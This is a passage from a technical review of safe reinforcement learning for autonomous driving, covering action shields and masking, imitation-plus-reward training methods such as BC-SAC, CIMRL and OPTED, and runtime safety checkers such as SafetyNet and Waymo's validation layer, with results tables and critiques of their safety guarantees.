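A shield complicates training because the car may not carry out the action the policy proposes. In the car-following example, projection replaces proposed accelerations of +2, 0 and −1 m/s² with braking at 1.9 m/s². All three proposals therefore receive the same reward, which gives no indication that −1 was closest to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

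In the 2023 benchmark, having the critic learn the value of the executed action instead of the proposed one improved training with projection but worsened it with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues think the results worsened with replacement because it changes the action more, so the executed action is less likely to be one that the policy would have chosen. The drop was largest for PPO, because it is designed to train on data from the current policy.

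Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of combining projection with an actor-critic method. The first treats the projection as part of the simulator, so the critic learns the value of proposed actions. The second treats it as the last layer of the policy and passes the training signal back through it. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable result is the same for both.

In practice, aliasing did more harm when the shield was part of the policy than when it was part of the simulator. In the example, a small change to the proposed action doesn't change the executed action, so the training signal through the projection is zero. When the shield is part of the simulator, the critic has to learn from experience that these proposals are equally good.

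The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.39 for proposing +2, 0.19 for proposing 0 and 0.09 for proposing −1, so the policy can learn which way to adjust its proposals. Markgraf and colleagues developed a similar penalty for shields inside the policy. With suitable remedies, these shields matched or outperformed shields outside the policy in a range of tasks.

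Shielded training can also be faster than learning from penalties alone. Kochdumper and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden area. The shielded policy converged after 400,000 steps and never entered the area. A policy trained with only a penalty for violations needed 2 million steps and still entered the area after training.

### Lane changes and highway driving

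Masking suits decisions such as lane changes, where the policy has only a few options. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes an earlier system by Krasowski and colleagues. That system used set-based prediction to remove any lane change that could bring the car into space another vehicle might occupy. If no safe option remained, adaptive cruise control took over. On highD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic, the system avoided all collisions and learned substantially faster than a policy that explored without a mask.

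Other masks offer weaker protection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses probabilistic predictions of traffic, which take less computation but leave out many cases in which another driver behaves adversarially. Delavari and colleagues tested masks that only stop the policy from turning the steering wheel too far in one step. These masks are meant to speed up learning and don't check for collisions.

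In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) masked actions by checking the braking distances to four surrounding vehicles. The policy chooses between speeding up, slowing down, keeping its speed and changing lanes. If the check rejects its choice, another network, trained without that option, chooses instead. The table shows the percentage of test drives without a collision. In the adversarial tests, nearby vehicles sometimes forced their way into the car's lane.

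| CARLA test | Plain RL | RL with multiplier | Simple action check | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Merging | 97.3 | 57.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Exiting | 62.1 | 40.0 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 5.0 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 92.9 |
| Merging, adversarial | 62.0 | 48.7 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| Exiting, adversarial | 27.5 | 64.2 | 66.6 | 92.7 |

On a road with more than two lanes, the method had no collisions in normal traffic but had collisions in 13.4 per cent of adversarial drives. The check assumes the danger comes from braking, so it can let the car speed up beside a vehicle that is about to cut in. Part of the improvement over the simple check came from better rules for judging which lane a vehicle is in. For example, if a vehicle ahead is close to the lane line, the car must keep a safe distance in both lanes. Adding these and related rules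 to the simple check raised its score in the adversarial two-lane test from 38.0 to 87.5 per cent.

The mask also doesn't meet the definition of a verified action. When the car is too close to all four vehicles, the mask's table lists keeping the current speed as safe, although none of the distance checks supports this. The test speeds were low for a highway, with a top speed of 10 m/s for the car and starting speeds of 5 to 6 m/s for the traffic.

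### Reinforcement learning with model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of actions by optimisation, carries out only the first one, and then plans again. It can serve as a shield if every plan must stay in safe states and end in a set of states where the car can remain safe indefinitely. The shield looks for such a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal. If it finds none, the car continues with the previous plan, which was known to end safely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025) applies the approach to a drifting vehicle. In traffic, however, the safe end states change as other vehicles move, and Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to preserve the proof of safety.

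*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a 2023 conference) uses an RL policy to propose a starting path, which model predictive control (MPC) then refines. The starting path matters because an MPC planner often simplifies the problem around it to run fast enough, and then finds only the best path nearby. If it starts with a path to the left of an obstacle, it may miss a better one to the right.

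They tested the combination in 1,000 simulated drives on a three-lane highway. The table shows the percentage that ended in a collision or with the car leaving the road.

| Traffic | RL alone | MPC alone | RL and MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30.8 | 62.5 | 21.5 |
| Dense | 54.0 | 78.8 | 35.3 |

The combination was clearly better than either method alone, but it still failed in more than a fifth of drives in light traffic. The planner's collision constraints are soft by Krasowski and colleagues' definition, because they contain slack variables that let the optimiser violate a constraint in return for a penalty. The planner therefore always has a path to follow, but that path may lead to a collision.

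### What can break the guarantee

A common objection to worst-case prediction is that it can leave the car with no verified action. Suppose a vehicle cuts in five metres ahead of the car while both are travelling at 20 m/s. The car needs a gap of 8.3 metres, so even full braking fails the check. A crash isn't necessarily likely, because if the other vehicle keeps its speed, half a second of braking at 2 m/s² makes the state safe again, although the car has no safety guarantee during that time.

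A shield that includes cut-ins in its model can avoid this gap in the proof, but the car must then keep its distance from vehicles that will probably stay in their lanes. Engineers can limit the problem by predicting only lawful behaviour, updating the predictions often, and always keeping a verified fallback plan ready. The fallback stays valid as long as other road users behave in ways the model covers.

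Perception errors are harder to handle. A shield can allow for a known measurement error. If the gap in the car-following example might be one metre shorter than measured, the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² instead of 1.9. But no such margin covers a pedestrian the sensors miss. Krasowski and colleagues accept that the perception system would need verification too. Yan and colleagues avoided the problem by taking exact positions and speeds from the simulator, so their results don't show how the mask would perform with real sensors.

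The guarantee also covers only the policy and the shield together. If the shield corrects dangerous actions without any signal to the policy, training does little to discourage them, and the car could crash without the shield. Penalizing interventions makes the policy less dependent on the shield. This produced the lowest intervention rates in the 2023 benchmark, but a low rate doesn't prove that the policy is safe alone, so the shield has to stay in place when the car drives on the road.

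## Training with both demonstrations and rewards

A shield can block a dangerous action, but it doesn't teach a policy to merge smoothly or keep a normal speed. Recordings of human driving contain that knowledge, and a reward can supply what they lack, a measure of how bad a collision is. Researchers therefore often train on both. Their methods differ in what they leave to each source:

| Method | Demonstrations supply | Reward supplies |
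|---|---|---|
| Joint loss | Speed, route-following and traffic rules | Distance from other vehicles and the road edge |
| Choosing among imitated paths | A short list of paths | The choice between them |
| RL held close to human behaviour | A preference for human ways of reaching the goal | Most of the driving skill |
| Reward-trained teacher | The camera policy's starting skill | The teacher's skill, which the camera policy copies |

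### A joint loss

Waymo's BC-SAC, from 2022, was the first method to apply this combination to a large body of real urban driving. SAC stands for soft actor-critic, an RL algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. *Imitation Is Not Enough* adds the RL and cloning objectives together:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ln \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

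The first term comes from the policy's own simulated drives and the second from the recorded drives $\mathcal{D}$. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on imitation, not on a safety penalty. Both terms shape the policy in situations like those in the recordings, but the reward has most of the influence in situations the recordings don't cover, because there is no human driving to imitate.

The reward contains only two penalties:

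$$r_t = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\ -2,\ 0)$$

$d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip keeps the second penalty between −2 and 0. A car loses 0.6 points per step when it is 0.4 metres from another vehicle, and 1 point when it touches one. It also loses 1 point per step at the road edge, and 2 points a metre beyond it. These graded penalties led to fewer failures than a simple −1 for each collision or departure from the road.

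The reward doesn't mention the destination, traffic lights or comfort, so the policy has to learn about them from the recordings. Where the two objectives disagree, the result depends on $\lambda$. Suppose human drivers pass parked cars with a gap of 0.6 metres, and the imitation loss is $\lambda(\text{gap} - 0.6)^2$. For gaps up to a metre, the best compromise is

$$\text{gap} = 0.6 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

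This gives 0.7 metres for $\lambda = 5$ and 0.85 for $\lambda = 2$. The policy keeps the full metre only if $\lambda$ is 1.25 or less. Waymo's researchers found their settings by trial and list this choice among the method's limitations.

The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. A classifier estimated how likely one of Waymo's planners would be to crash, or nearly crash, in each segment. All the methods did best when trained on the riskiest 10 per cent of segments, and the results below come from that training. A failure is a segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road, and progress is the distance the car covers relative to the human driver.

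| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The closed-loop imitation method lets the policy drive in simulation and rewards it when a second network can't distinguish its driving from a human's. On the hardest segments, BC-SAC had 38 per cent fewer failures than this method. Over all segments, BC-SAC covered less distance and had slightly more failures, although the difference in failures is within the variation between training runs. The paper doesn't report distance separately for the hardest segments, so some of the improvement there may come from BC-SAC driving more slowly.

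The comparison puts RL without imitation at a disadvantage, because the reward was designed to be used with imitation and doesn't include progress. Adding a small progress term to BC-SAC's reward let the car drive considerably further with little loss of safety.

The reward also made the method less dependent on data. When both methods were trained on only the hardest 1 per cent of segments, cloning's failure rate over all segments rose from 3.6 to 6.9 per cent, while BC-SAC's rose from 2.8 to 3.4 per cent. However, BC-SAC's progress fell to 75 per cent.

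*IGDrivSim* (2024) uses a joint loss to address a different weakness of cloning. Recorded human drivers may have reacted to things the policy can't observe, so copying their actions can be misleading. Adding RL with a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for cloning, improved the policy's safety scores in this situation.

### Choosing among imitated paths

Imitation and RL can train separate parts of a driving policy, whereas a joint loss applies both to every action. In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020), Cao, Bıyık and colleagues cloned several driving styles, such as timid and aggressive, and used RL to switch between them. They chose this split because an aggressive style is easy to demonstrate but hard to describe in a reward, while people can't easily demonstrate when to change style. RL then has only a few options to explore, and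 a simple reward for speed and safety is enough.

Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, apply a similar division to individual paths. They developed the method at Nuro, a self-driving company. A cloned model proposes several paths for the next few seconds, and RL trains four components to choose between them:

- The **task critic** estimates the future reward from following each path, for example for progress along the route.
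- The **risk critic** estimates the future cost of violations such as collisions.
- The **task policy** gives a higher probability to paths with a high task value.
- The **recovery policy** gives a higher probability to paths with a low risk.

Suppose the risk threshold is 0.1 and the cloned model proposes these four paths:

| Path | Probability under task policy | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 50% | 0.30 |
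| Slow slightly | 30% | 0.08 |
| Slow a lot | 15% | 0.03 |
| Change lane | 5% | 0.40 |

Booher and colleagues explain that the system uses a learned estimate of risk instead of a reachable set, and masks the paths whose estimated risk is above the threshold. The car therefore has a 67 per cent probability of slowing slightly and a 33 per cent probability of slowing a lot. If a van pulls out and all four paths exceed the threshold, the recovery policy chooses instead.

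The system excludes paths whose estimated risk is above a threshold, so a small change in estimated risk near that threshold could make the car switch abruptly between paths. To make switching less abrupt, training divides each path's task value by a number that grows with its risk, so risky paths become less attractive before they reach the threshold.

The design comes from Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, who developed it for robots. Their risk critic learns the relation

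$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the robot is violating a constraint and 0 otherwise. Since a violation ends the episode, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ with no discounting is the probability that one will ever occur. Before training, the researchers collected examples of violations on purpose, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. The critic could then recognise danger before the robot began to explore.

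To deal with action aliasing, they also trained the task policy as if its own proposed action had led to the outcome whenever the recovery policy took over. This let the task policy learn what happened after each proposal. Without this step, the robot rarely completed its task.

In six simulated tasks, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The risk critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't get the robot out of it.

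Booher and colleagues tested CIMRL in Waymax, using an existing path-prediction network called MTR to propose paths. Displacement is the average distance from the recorded human path.

| Method | Displacement | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned model, most likely path | 29.9 m | 41.3% | 14.2% |
| Cloned model, random choice by probability | 30.8 m | 43.3% | 15.4% |
| RL alone | 0.6 m | 18.0% | 24.7% |
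| CIMRL | 1.6 m | 16.8% | 21.7% |

CIMRL more than halved the cloned model's collisions but left the road about 50% more often. Booher and colleagues call its off-road rate competitive. They explain that small errors in the car's heading build up until the cloned model proposes destinations off the road. A policy that has to choose from these proposals can't easily recover.

The cloned model was a weak baseline, since it ended up 30 metres from the human path on average. CIMRL beat RL alone by only 1 to 3 percentage points, and RL alone stayed closer to the human path. Both did worse than the RL policies that Fu and colleagues trained and tested in Waymax with replayed cars, although the set-ups differ. Those policies collided in 8.7 per cent of scenes.

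Nuro also tested the method on 30,000 difficult scenes of its own. The paper gives these results only relative to the cloned policy, whose rates it sets to 100.

| Method | Collisions | Getting stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 100 | 100 |
| CIMRL, cloned paths | 82 | 55 |
| CIMRL, cloned and rule-based paths | 88 | 17 |

Adding paths from a rule-based planner greatly reduced how often the car got stuck, but made the reduction in collisions a third smaller. The absolute rates are unknown, so an 18 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent or from 0.1 per cent to 0.082 per cent, and the first would matter far more on a road. These results come from simulation, although the paper labels them "real world". Nuro then ran CIMRL policies on public roads, but the paper gives no collision or takeover rates for those drives.

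### RL held close to human behaviour

In BC-SAC and CIMRL, human driving still supplies much of the skill. Cornelisse and colleagues instead rely on self-play for almost all of it, and use human data only to counter the alien conventions mentioned earlier. Their method, published in June 2026, has two stages:

1. They clone a small policy, called the anchor, from a few recorded drives and then freeze it.
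2. They train a new policy by self-play. It earns 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and incurs a penalty for differing from the anchor.

The loss in the second stage is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}\Big]$$

where $o$ is what the car observes, $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi_\theta$ is the new policy and $\lambda$ is 0.075. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose that at a junction the anchor waits with a probability of 80 per cent and drives on with a probability of 20 per cent. The divergence is 0.19 for a policy that does each half the time, and 1.91 for one that drives on 95 per cent of the time.

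This measure mainly penalises a policy for failing to do what people usually do, and gives a smaller penalty for adding actions that people almost never take. If the anchor waits 99.9 per cent of the time and the policy drives on 20 per cent of the time, the divergence is only 0.22. Preventing occasional but dangerous departures from human behaviour therefore depends mostly on the reward.

Unlike the cloning term in BC-SAC, the penalty applies in the situations that the new policy reaches, where the anchor may be unreliable. An anchor trained on 30 minutes of human data reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of test scenes, but it still improved the policy trained with it. The table gives results for 10,000 test scenes with replayed traffic. SMART is a traffic model trained by imitation and fine-tuned in closed loop.

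| Method | Human driving copied | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 99.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 99.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 76.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 88.5% |

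Training with thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data didn't reduce them further. The remaining collisions were also less severe. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23 to 2 per cent. Slower driving is probably part of the reason, because the average drive took 6.4 seconds with the anchor and 3.8 without it.

Meanwhile, the off-road rate more than doubled. Some of this increase may come from the recordings and the way the simulator represents actions. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' movements, the simulator counted 0.8 per cent of drives as off-road, or 1.2 per cent after they rounded the movements to the policy's fixed set of actions. A policy that follows human paths more closely may reproduce these apparent violations. The researchers didn't test this explanation, so the rise could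 also mean the policy drives less safely near the edge of the road.

Training also used recorded data beyond the 30 minutes of demonstrations. Maps, starting positions and goals came from 50,000 recorded scenes totalling 125 hours. When trained on only ten of those scenes, with the same anchor, the policy had at-fault collisions in 14 per cent of tests. The method needs much less demonstration data, but it still needs varied training scenes.

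### A reward-trained teacher for a camera policy

The self-play policy depends on privileged information, so it can't drive from camera images. Training a camera policy directly by RL would mean rendering images for millions of drives. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, published in September, avoid this by using RL only to train a teacher. The student has already learned to drive from images by cloning. Fine-tuning then repeats these steps:

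1. The student drives in AlpaSim, which renders realistic images from reconstructions of recorded drives.
2. At each moment, the researchers copy the positions of all vehicles into a fast simulator without images.
3. The teacher drives on from there, which produces a path.
4. The student learns to match that path from its own camera images.

This method is DAgger with a teacher trained on rewards. It is similar to the approach of Rowe and colleagues, but here the student is already trained and the images are realistic. The teacher's reward depends on progress, collisions and leaving the road. The teacher's training drives continue after a collision, so it also learns to recover from mistakes.

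The table compares fine-tuning methods for two camera policies, LTFv6 and VaVAM, on 441 scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or moves too far sideways from the recorded path. Otherwise its score depends on progress. "Imitation with recovery" guides a drifting car back to the recorded path and trains the policy on the result.

| Fine-tuning | LTFv6 score | LTFv6 at-fault collisions | VaVAM score | VaVAM at-fault collisions |
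|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 10.2% | 3.9 | 18.6% |
| Cloning | 12.8 | 26.0% | 25.2 | 12.8% |
| Imitation with recovery | 32.9 | 17.1% | 30.7 | 11.0% |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 23.4% | 37.1 | 13.5% |

OPTED gave both policies their highest scores, but the share of scenes in which LTFv6 caused a collision more than doubled. Da Col and colleagues note that the original policy often left the road early, which ended the scene before it could hit anything. They found that LTFv6 drove a similar distance per collision before and after fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning taught it to stay on the road and drive further, but did not make it better at avoiding other vehicles.

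The same paper compares cloning, RL and OPTED on one student in a simulator without images, where RL can train for as long as necessary. In the distance per infraction metric, infractions are at-fault collisions and departures from the road.

| Training | Scene score | Distance per infraction |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 68.2 | 0.25 km |
| Cloning, then RL | 93.9 | 3.47 km |
| Cloning, then OPTED | 93.0 | 2.86 km |
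| Teacher | 93.3 | 3.17 km |

Unlike the RL policy in Waymo's experiment, these policies earned reward for progress, and RL improved greatly on cloning. OPTED nearly matched RL, and its student needed only 6,800 drives to reach 95 per cent of the teacher's score, compared with 6.2 million for RL. But the teacher had trained on 22 million drives, so OPTED mainly moves practice to a simulator where it takes few resources, rather than reducing the total.

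The teacher that drove best did not train the best student. A teacher with a memory of earlier moments drove 3.74 km per infraction, further than the teacher the researchers chose, but its student drove only 2.08 km per infraction. The researchers suggest that the teacher's decisions depended on a history it lacked when they placed it in the middle of a student's drive.

A student can also inherit gaps in the teacher's reward. Neither the teacher's reward nor the AlpaSim score penalises running red lights. The paper includes a case where the fine-tuned VaVAM stops correctly at a red light, but one example isn't enough to tell whether copying the teacher made such stops more or less common.

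### How replayed traffic affects these comparisons

The main collision figures for all four methods come from log replay, which can unfairly favour human-like driving. A policy that keeps to the human driver's path and timing avoids the collisions described earlier, in which a replayed car hits a vehicle that has diverged from the recording.

The bias seems to have worked against BC-SAC. Such collisions made up 15 of its 40 sampled failures, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. If the same proportions held on the hardest segments, excluding these collisions would lower BC-SAC's failure rate there from 2.6 to about 1.6 per cent and that of closed-loop imitation from 4.2 to about 3.6 per cent. This is a rough correction based on small samples, but it suggests that BC-SAC's advantage is real.

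The bias probably favoured self-play with an anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their policies in 200 scenes with many interactions, using both replayed cars and cars that follow the intelligent driver model. The table shows at-fault collision rates.

| Human driving copied | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
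| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

With 30 minutes of data, the improvement is 2.3 percentage points in replayed traffic but only 1 point in reactive traffic. With three hours of data, the improvement in reactive traffic almost disappears. Each rate has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so the differences between anchors may be due to chance. The anchor probably helps, but by less than the headline result suggests. Reactive cars are also an imperfect substitute for human drivers because they follow a simple formula.

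The same bias may help explain why imitation with recovery caused fewer collisions than OPTED for both camera policies. Imitation with recovery trains the car to return to the recorded path, where replayed vehicles are least likely to be in the way. Counting only at-fault collisions reduces the bias by excluding most cases in which another car hits the policy's car from behind. Some bias remains, because a car that reaches a junction earlier than the human did can still drive into the side of a replayed vehicle that would have slowed down in real traffic.

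### Does any of these methods enforce a constraint?

BC-SAC and self-play with an anchor both use soft constraints. Their collision penalties are weighed against other terms in the objective, and neither method limits violations or checks the final action. *Imitation Is Not Enough* leaves explicit safety constraints to future work. OPTED doesn't constrain the student's actions either; the student learns to produce paths similar to those of a teacher that learned from penalties.

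A method can enforce a limit without the limit being about safety. Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, train a simulated racing driver to be fast while remaining similar to professional drivers. They require

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^{\text{style}}_t] \ge \hat{R}$$

where $r^{\text{style}}$ measures similarity to the professionals. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on similarity. In ordinary traffic, a limit of this kind would make a policy more predictable, but it would also hold the policy to any unsafe habits in the recordings.

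CIMRL comes closest to a hard constraint, because it compares every proposed path with a risk threshold before the car moves. Booher and colleagues say the framework establishes safety guarantees, but Thananjeyan and colleagues, whose method they adapted, list formal guarantees as future work. Thananjeyan and colleagues say the robot will avoid likely violations if the risk critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk. Neither paper proves that a trained network meets these conditions. If the critic assigns a risk of 0.05 to a path that will probably end in a crash, a threshold of 0.1 lets the path through. Even with a perfect critic, that threshold would allow a path with a 9 per cent chance of a collision.

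The recovery policy can't guarantee safety either, because it must pick from the proposed paths. If they all lead to a collision, it can only choose the one with the lowest estimated risk. Nuro's system can include rule-based backup plans among these paths, such as an emergency stop, but someone still has to show that the backup is safe in the current situation. A separate program could check this without the risk critic, because CIMRL produces complete paths before the car follows any of them.

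## Checking a trained driver while it drives

Engineers can add a separate check, like the one suggested for CIMRL, to any policy that outputs complete paths, however it learned to drive. If no path passes the check, a fallback takes over. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this arrangement to the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller replaces a high-performance one when safety is at risk. Engineers then need to verify only the checker and the fallback, which can be far simpler than a neural network.

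### One cycle from proposal to fallback

*AutoAgent0* (2026), published in October, puts such a safety filter around existing driving policies in simulation without retraining them. With its main policy, a camera-based planner called SparseDriveV2, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The policy proposes up to 30 paths for the next four seconds.
2. A separate detector uses cameras, lidar and radar to locate vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles.
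3. The checker predicts their movements. It assumes that drivers hold their present controls and that anyone walking continues in the same direction at 1.5 m/s or faster.
4. It rejects any path that would hit a vehicle or obstacle within 1.5 seconds, or a pedestrian within 3 seconds. If the car needs longer than that to stop, the checker looks further ahead.
5. It scores the other paths and discards those below 0.43. The car starts to follow the best one.
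6. If no path remains, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, picks one of 15 set manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Software turns the choice into paths, which must pass the same checks. The model gets up to three attempts.
7. If those fail too, the car brakes, whether or not braking would pass the checks.

The score in step 5 is

$$G \times \frac{5T + 5P + 2L}{12}$$

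$G$ is 1 for a path that passes the collision checks and ends on the road, 0.5 if it ends on the shoulder, and 0 otherwise. $T$ is 1 if the car's time to collision stays long enough and 0 if it doesn't. $P$ measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and $L$ is 1 if the path ends near the centre of a lane.

A path that leaves too little time to collision with another vehicle can still pass the check. With $T = 0$ and $L = 1$, it needs a $P$ of about 0.63, which takes an average speed of only 3.2 m/s. Progress can therefore make up for a small safety margin, just as it can in a weighted reward. Pedestrians are an exception, because too little time to collision with one sets $G$ to 0.

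The checker also uses a single prediction for each vehicle instead of a reachable set, so it can accept a path that becomes dangerous if another driver swerves. It therefore gives no guarantee in Krasowski and colleagues' sense. Still, it prevented most collisions on Fail2Drive's 200 CARLA routes, half of which contain unfamiliar hazards. In the table, a successful route has no collision, traffic violation or timeout.

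| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| + checks, with braking as the fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| + corrections to the detected scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| + recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

With checks alone, the car had 79 per cent fewer collisions but completed slightly fewer routes, because braking doesn't get it past an obstacle. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving again but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking. When the checker received exact positions from the simulator, success rose to 90.3 per cent, so detection errors caused many of the remaining failures.

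The recovery results don't yet apply to a real car because the simulator paused, typically for about four seconds, while the vision-language model chose a manoeuvre. A car moving at 10 m/s would travel about 40 metres in that time. The checks are much faster, taking about 0.08 seconds for a batch of paths.

### SafetyNet on the road

An earlier design, *SafetyNet*, put a rule-based checker around a planner that had learned from 300 hours of human driving. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) developed it at Level 5, then the self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, and used it to control a real car in San Francisco.

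The checker tests whether the car can physically follow the path, using limits on acceleration, curvature and how abruptly either changes. It also rejects paths that run a red light or stop sign, violate right of way or leave the road. It compares the path with the predicted positions of other road users and checks following distance and time to collision. If the path fails, the system generates alternatives that follow the lane at a steady speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or make an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on these and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the original path.

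The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles. "Passive driving" means the car was at least 5 m/s slower than the recorded human and had fallen behind.

| Event | Planner alone | With checker and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The filter prevented 95 per cent of collisions, but the car still had one every 350 km. That is far worse than human drivers, although the simulator also counted passing within 5 centimetres of something as a collision. The other simulated road users could brake for the car, which probably reduced collisions both with and without the filter.

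Vitelli and colleagues found that the filter kept collisions low even with planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. They see this as an advantage, because developers can test immature planners more safely. But it also makes the collision rate of the planner and filter together a poor measure of how well the planner drives.

Many rejected paths came from weaknesses in the planner, which cut corners when turning and didn't sufficiently account for the size of large vehicles such as buses. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming cars, which the researchers attribute to the artificial disturbances they had added to the training data. The filter also had weaknesses. In one simulated failure, it let the car drive close to the centre line just before an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback couldn't restore a comfortable distance.

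In the road test, the car drove more than 150 miles with human safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control about 7.9 per cent of the time. At the simulated collision rate, a drive of that length would have an even chance of avoiding a collision, so the road test provides little evidence about safety.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo uses a similar arrangement in its driverless cars. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, describes an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

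Waymo's checking layer is partly learned. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Learning may help the layer judge situations that are hard to describe in rules, but a learned checker can also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Waymo doesn't explain which checks are fixed formulas and which rely on a network.

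It's also unclear how independent the checking layer is. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one foundation model generates both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If the checking layer relies on those signals, an error in the shared model could affect both the path and the check.

A checker catches fewer dangerous paths if it fails to detect the same objects as the policy. Suppose one path in 10,000 is dangerous and the checker misses 1 per cent of dangerous paths. If its errors are independent of the policy's, one path in a million is both dangerous and accepted. But if half the dangerous paths involve an object that neither the policy nor the checker detects, about one path in 20,000 is both dangerous and accepted.

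In its descriptions, Waymo doesn't say how often the layer intervenes, how many interventions are unnecessary or what the car does after a rejection. Its crash record covers the whole system, so it doesn't provide this information either.

Thirumalai told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has direct experience of this, but Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour it over newer competitors.

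### Filters around imitated and reward-trained policies

A filter prevents some dangerous actions, but each correction also changes what the policy encounters next. This can be a problem for a policy trained by imitation, because no filter corrected the people in the recordings, so a correction may lead to situations the recordings don't cover.

The clearest evidence comes from robot arms, not driving. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) trained an arm on 50 human demonstrations to put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones from the same table. They compared two safety filters. One used a control barrier function, which pushed the arm away from the person's hand. The other kept the arm on its intended path and only slowed or stopped it.

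This path-consistent filter plans a short movement along the path, followed by a stop. It then computes the reachable sets of the arm and the hand. If they could meet before the arm stops, the filter rejects the plan and carries out the last stopping movement it verified.

The arm completed the task in 80 per cent of trials with path-consistent filtering and 43 per cent with the barrier function. Without a filter, it succeeded in 77 per cent, but it broke the safety limit in every trial. The barrier function often pushed the arm into positions outside the training data, and the policy struggled to recover from them.

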